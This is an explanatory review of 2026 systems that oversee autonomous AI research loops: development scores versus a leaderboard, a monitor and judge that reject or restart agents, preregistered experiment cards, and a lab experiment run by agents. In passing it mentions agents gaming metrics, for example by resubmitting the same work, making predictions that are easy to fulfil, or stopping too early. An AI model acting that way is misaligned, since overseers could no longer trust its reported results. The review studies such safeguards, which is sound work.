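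Three systems from 2026 check whether the loop is going wrong as it runs. One compares the agents' score with an outside score, another breaks the score down by subgroup, and the third makes the agent predict each result.

### A development score that stopped predicting the leaderboard

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that spent several weeks improving Nemotron 3 Nano, Nvidia's open language model with 30 billion parameters, through post-training, the further training a model receives after it has learned from a large body of text. People prepared the starting code and did not intervene after that. The goal was to do well in an Nvidia contest on Kaggle in which a model must infer the rule behind a puzzle, such as how one string of bits turns into another.

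The agents could compute a development score themselves, while the contest's public leaderboard scored submissions on hidden problems. In each round, eight identical agents started from the same code. One retrained it unchanged to show how much scores varied by chance, and the other seven each tried a different kind of change. A collector agent then read all the results, fetched the leaderboard and wrote a report comparing the two scores. A meta agent used the report to rewrite the search policy, which was the instructions for the next round. The leaderboard scores therefore reached the policy once per round, or four times in the campaign.

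Shi and colleagues first tried separate agents for data, training and evaluation, which passed unfinished work to each other. They gave this up because unnoticed changes accumulated along with the intended ones, so the results were no longer comparable.

| Round | Development score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting code | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
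| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The development and leaderboard scores rose together for two rounds. In round 3 the agents raised the development score to a record, largely by training on equation puzzles, the model's weakest type. Accuracy on these puzzles rose from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, but the leaderboard score barely moved. When the agents gave equation puzzles less weight, accuracy on them fell but the leaderboard score did not. The meta agent concluded that these puzzles were not holding the model back. For round 4 it asked for changes that might lower the development score but raise the leaderboard score, such as rebalancing the types of puzzle in the training data.

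Shi and colleagues call this a discovery, because the loop changed what it counted as evidence. But people had already written fixed rules that the meta agent could not edit. These rules made the leaderboard authoritative and required the agent to treat the gap between the scores as a warning. The agents worked out which puzzles were misleading and what to try instead, but the rules had already settled which score to believe. By the definitions in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, this is bounded self-refinement, in which a fixed external evaluator determines what counts as an improvement.

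### What a one-point gain is worth

The eight-point gap in round 3 is too large to be noise, but the one-point gain in round 4 could easily be. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026), which appears to use the same benchmark, puts the hidden test at about 500 problems. The standard error of a score of 0.85 on 500 problems is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85\times0.15}{500}}\approx 0.016$$

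One point is only five problems, less than one standard error. Comparing two models on the same problems is somewhat more precise, but NVIDIA's *Lessons From the Leaderboard*, a review of the contest, warns that scores could move by a few points across repeated submissions. The campaign is good evidence that the loop detected a misleading score, but weak evidence that the new policy improved the model.

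The system's rank is also provisional. It was eighth of about 4,000 on June 1, one point behind the leader, but Nvidia based the final ranking on a private leaderboard. One team that placed second on the public leaderboard finished sixth on the private one. A-EVO Lab's *Autonomous research at frontier scale*, the project's own page, describes the discovery as "un-replicated" and limited to one benchmark and one base model.

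A better development set might have exposed the problem without the leaderboard. According to *A Verifiable Search*, the same programs generated the training and test puzzles, so 100 held-out problems of each type predict the leaderboard well. Amazon's agents may have had too many equation puzzles in their development set, or may have overfitted the ones they had. Their decision to rebalance the puzzle types fits the first explanation but does not rule out the second.

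Reading the leaderboard only once per round limits how quickly the loop can overfit to it. But a misleading development score can then waste a whole round of training before it is compared with the leaderboard, as happened in round 3. The comparison would also miss any fault that affects both scores. For example, a model could raise both by learning patterns specific to the puzzle generators, without getting better at reasoning in general.

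### When a rising average hides a loss

Shi and colleagues' development score combined several types of puzzle. NVIDIA advises contestants to track each type separately, because a gain in one can come with a loss in another. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026) proposes a loop that checks for such losses before it accepts a change.

Suppose 90% of cases belong to one group and 10% to another. A change that adds 2 points in the large group and costs 10 in the small one moves the average by

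$$0.9\times2+0.1\times(-10)=0.8$$

so the loop sees an improvement. The small group could lose almost 18 points before the average stopped rising. Now suppose a second change adds 0.7 points in both groups.

| | Large group | Small group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First change | +2.0 | −10.0 | +0.8 |
| Second change | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 |

A greedy loop keeps the first change, although most researchers would prefer the second. Srinivasan and Paragiri call this an inversion because the average ranks the wrong candidate first. Measuring the average more accurately would not help.

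Their loop has a monitor, a separate program that starts the research agent and controls its terminal. When an experiment has finished and its result files have stopped changing, the monitor sends a summary to a judge model. For each serious candidate, the run has to record which parts of the data improve, which get worse, and which permitted inputs distinguish the two. It must also test that explanation. The judge then assigns the candidate one of five roles:

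- a score winner that fails in some subgroup
- a candidate that holds up both overall and by subgroup
- a tradeoff that repairs one part and damages another
- a failure that rules out a direction
- a forbidden shortcut

The monitor can reject a candidate that the agent would have accepted, and it can restart an agent that has signaled it is finished. Srinivasan and Paragiri argue that no prompt can restart an agent, since a prompt has no effect once the agent has stopped.

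### Burning forests and a tied score

Srinivasan and Paragiri tested the loop on the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns. The agent, running on GPT-5.5, looked for a better global formula using inputs such as dryness, rainfall and temperature. It could not use latitude and longitude or write special rules for named regions. The existing formula predicted too much fire in several places that rarely burn. Simply lowering the predictions can make them worse in boreal forests, the northern forests where large fires do occur.

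In the clearest run, the agent produced two versions of the same idea.

| Version | Overall score | Change in boreal score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.6774 | −0.086 | Rejected |
| Gentler | 0.6767 | −0.004 | Accepted |

The judge rejected the version with the higher overall score because of the boreal result, and the decision looks right. But the overall scores differ by only 0.0007, which Srinivasan and Paragiri consider noise. The average was effectively tied, which is a milder fault than a misleading ranking. Both versions also scored within 0.006 of the original formula, too small a difference to show that the accepted one was an improvement.

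The monitor also kept agents from stopping too early. In one run, it made the agent try combinations it had skipped, but the run still ended with the original formula. In another, it did not let the agent finish with a candidate whose score was within noise of the baseline.

Some evidence suggests that instructions alone would not have been enough. The ordinary prompt already required regional checks, yet an agent working under it found a useful mechanism that made results worse in the boreal regions. Adding a paragraph encouraging the agent to borrow ideas from other fields did not improve the best results. But one of the strongest candidates came from a run without the monitor. Only one run both showed the inversion clearly and finished with a proper record, so nobody yet knows how often the monitor changes the outcome. The judge also ran on the same model as the agent, so it may miss the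 same problems.

A subgroup audit can protect only the groups that someone has thought to separate. It also brings back the problem of noise, because subgroups are small. In a test of 500 cases, the 10% group has 50, and a loss of 10 points is five cases. Checking many groups makes false alarms likely too. If a loop checks 20 groups with a test that wrongly reports harm 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

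$$1-0.95^{20}\approx0.64$$

A false-alarm rate of 0.25% per group would keep the total near 5%, but the loop would miss more real losses. A sensible compromise is to choose a few important groups before the search begins, set the largest acceptable loss for each, and repeat any measurement that falls near the limit.

### Predictions that the agent cannot rewrite

An agent can also explain away a bad result by changing what it says it expected. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, tried to prevent this in a loop at the California Institute of Technology. The agents improved software that steers a simulated four-legged robot around obstacles. The robot trained at one obstacle density and was tested at six, up to four times as dense. The three densities above the training level made up two thirds of the score, so an agent could not score well by tuning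 the robot only for the training density.

An earlier version of the loop had drifted into refining the current best design. In the new version, every experiment has a card with fixed fields, where the agents write down before training the reason for the experiment, the result they expect and the result that would prove them wrong. Nobody can change these entries once the experiment runs. Afterwards, the agents add the outcome, an analysis and the next open question. In one case, a change raised the score by 2.6 points, but the threshold on the card was 3, so the loop recorded the prediction as false.

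Failed predictions sometimes led to better experiments. One group of agents was training a robot to imitate an expert program, and two attempts failed. The agents found that the expert never moved sideways in its 8.65 million recorded steps, so the robot had no examples of sidestepping to learn from. They changed the expert to brake and sidestep, recorded new demonstrations and retrained the robot, which scored 90.96 out of 100, about 12 points above the reference design.

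Even with the cards, an agent can make a prediction that is easy to fulfill. About three quarters of predictions failed, so the agents do not seem to have done this often here. But a high failure rate can also mean that the agents forecast badly, and Zhang and colleagues found that some of their system's numerical predictions were routinely wrong.

### One researcher's judgment as a database

Zhang and colleagues used a separate program called kkanbu to make decisions about direction. It contains 54 statements about what one researcher considers good work, with reasons, confidence levels and links between related statements. One reads "a score I can't explain mechanistically isn't a real result to me". The researcher supplied 12 directly, and the rest came from interviews in which a model asked increasingly searching questions. To protect the researcher's privacy, the interviews combined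 real views about research with an invented life story.

When an agent asks a question, kkanbu finds statements with matching keywords and follows their links for up to two steps. A language model then writes an answer in the researcher's voice and attaches a confidence score. Agents consult kkanbu when choosing what to read, what to test, how to investigate a result and what to pursue next. The agents that write the code and run the experiments are not allowed to consult it.

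Zhang and colleagues ran the loop with and without kkanbu to find out what it contributed. Each version had eleven lines of research and used the experiment cards.

| | With kkanbu | Without kkanbu |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 45 | 34 |
| Failed predictions among completed experiments | 20 of 27 | 19 of 27 |
| Best trained design | 88.48 | 90.96 |
| Best design with a filter added after training | 92.43 | none tried |
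| Lines that beat their reference, by the project's own rule | 5 | 4 |
| Lines that beat it by a stricter statistical test | 2 | 3 |

kkanbu did not clearly improve the scores. The 92.43 came from a filter that changes the robot's speed commands when they would lead to a collision. It added 4.89 points to a finished design, but the agents chose the best of five filter settings on the same tests that produced the score, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated.

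Zhang and colleagues conclude that the cards and the division of work were enough to prevent drift. The experiment did not test this directly, because both versions had them. They are comparing against the earlier loop, which also differed in other ways.

The clearest differences were in what the agents tried. Five experiments with kkanbu adapted the robot's behavior after training, compared with none in the version without it. The version without kkanbu also repeated itself more. Seven lines of research independently identified the same fault in the expert program before one acted on it, and three tested the same reward for braking. With kkanbu, a failure in one line influenced the design of another within a day. But the database was frozen during the run, so it could not have stored these lessons. A shared log of failures might have had the same benefit without any model of a researcher's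 judgment.

A different person operated each version, so the operators' skill may account for some of the differences. The paper's descriptions of the second version also conflict. According to the main text, it had no record of the researcher's preferences, but according to an appendix, it had a fixed summary drawn from the same database. If the appendix is right, the experiment compared two ways of providing one person's judgment.

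### Whose judgment it repeats

kkanbu may repeat the researcher's biases. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the system's output cannot go beyond what kkanbu rates as good, and that another researcher's profile would lead to other experiments. The effect could be stronger than with a human supervisor, because all eleven lines rely on the same frozen opinions, whereas eleven people would at least have different blind spots.

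The bias also affects how Zhang and colleagues measured success. They credit kkanbu with a broader search because the agents explored all four approaches named in the profile, including adaptation after training. An agent that follows the profile is bound to do well on that measure. To test for real breadth, other researchers would have to judge the experiments without seeing the profile.

kkanbu did sometimes work against its own ideas. When one of its designs succeeded, it proposed a test that could show the design was flawed, and the test found a real cost in rooms with few obstacles. This can reveal a bad design but not a bad standard for judging designs. kkanbu also has no way to check new advice against what it said in earlier sessions. Of nine answers that it marked as low-confidence, it refused to give four and gave the other five with a warning.

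One improvement would be to build profiles of several researchers who disagree and compare what each would test next. An experiment that only one of them proposes might be a mistake or a good option the others have overlooked. The loop could try a few of these without much harm if most failed.

### A favorable result that the agents did not accept

A laboratory at the Institute of Science Tokyo tried some of these safeguards in a physical experiment. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins*, Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues (2026) report that agents chose a question, proved a mathematical result and tested it on a diamond. One agent acted as principal investigator and judged the others' work. People built the apparatus and set its safety limits.

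Finding a question took about 30 hours, during which the principal investigator rejected 75 proposals. The agents proposing ideas could not see each other's work but kept returning to the same few themes, which accounted for 52 of 56 early proposals. A manager agent noticed this and banned those themes. The next nine proposals covered seven new directions. The question the principal investigator finally accepted came from a revision of a rejected proposal.

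The experiment concerned tiny defects in diamond whose quantum spins respond to microwave pulses and change how brightly the diamond glows. The spins all respond slightly differently, so researchers need calibration measurements to predict how they will behave together. The agents proved that L² + 1 is the smallest number of different calibration measurements that suffices for any sequence of up to *L* pulses of a certain kind, which means ten measurements for three pulses.

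Their first plan for testing this would have proved little, because it included so many three-pulse measurements that ordinary interpolation could already predict the rest. The principal investigator rejected it and designed a test with ten calibration measurements and four withheld sequences. The agents would calculate a single contrast, *S*, from the withheld sequences. The new theory predicted that *S* would equal *P*, a value that depended on the calibration measurements, while two interpolation methods predicted zero.

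The agents set the rules for judging the result before taking any data. The measured contrast had to be within 20% of the prediction, and the error for each withheld sequence, rᵢ, had to be less than 30% of *P*:

$$0.8P<S<1.2P,\qquad |r_i|<0.3P\quad(i=1,\dots,4)$$

Each inequality has an upper and a lower limit, making ten accuracy criteria. Each criterion had to hold with 99% confidence. The experiment also had to pass several controls, including one that shifted the phase of every pulse by the same amount, which should not change the signal. If any control failed, the verdict was inconclusive, even if the predictions were accurate. Another agent tested the rules on 20,000 simulated experiments for each of several scenarios, including one with a wrongly programmed pulse.

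Researchers call this practice preregistration. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends it for studies in which AI agents are the participants, because running another configuration takes almost no resources and nothing discourages researchers from trying many. The same is true of a research loop whose experiments need few resources.

The first full run met all ten accuracy criteria but failed the phase controls. The controls were set to reject a sound experiment only once in 10,000 times, so the failure was unlikely to be chance. The agent running the equipment found that the signal had risen by 7.6% during the morning. It had also jumped by 2.9% at 11:48, when someone switched on the room lights. The experiment alternated between two programs every ten minutes, so measurements that should have matched were taken at different points in the drift.

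The principal investigator classified the run as inconclusive and kept that verdict. The agents then changed how they collected the data, but not the acceptance criteria. Switching programs every 30 seconds did not solve the problem in a short trial, but putting the phase changes inside a single program did. The final run lasted six hours, used a partly randomized measurement order, and passed every criterion and control. The measured contrast was 40.0 ± 0.4 thousandths of a weighted photon count per shot, compared with a prediction of 39.7 ± 1.3.

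The agents repeated the experiment to remove a fault that the controls had exposed. Repeating an experiment until it passes can be metric gaming, as it was when Arcadia's workers resubmitted the same blog post, but here the first result already favored the agents' theory, and the second run had to pass the same tests. Much of the credit belongs to the rule, which prevented the agents from dismissing the drift as harmless once the answer looked right. However, an agent had written the rule, and agents also found the cause of the failure.

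The safeguards have gaps. The principal investigator never saw the raw photon counts and relied on reports from the agent running the equipment, so a mistake in that agent's analysis could have passed unnoticed. One diagnostic failed because a number became too large for the program to store, and the agent corrected the calculation and applied it to the same data with the same cutoff. The measurements also cover much less than the mathematical proof does. The experiment tested only four sequences of three pulses, with fairly wide tolerances, and compared the theory with only two alternatives.

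A machine-learning loop could include a similar control by retraining an unchanged baseline at regular intervals. If the baseline's score moves by more than the usual noise, something other than the agent's changes is affecting the results. One of the eight agents in each of Amazon's post-training rounds already did this, though for a different purpose. Retraining the baseline takes computing time away from new ideas, but it can reveal changes that don't appear in the loop's hardware and software records.
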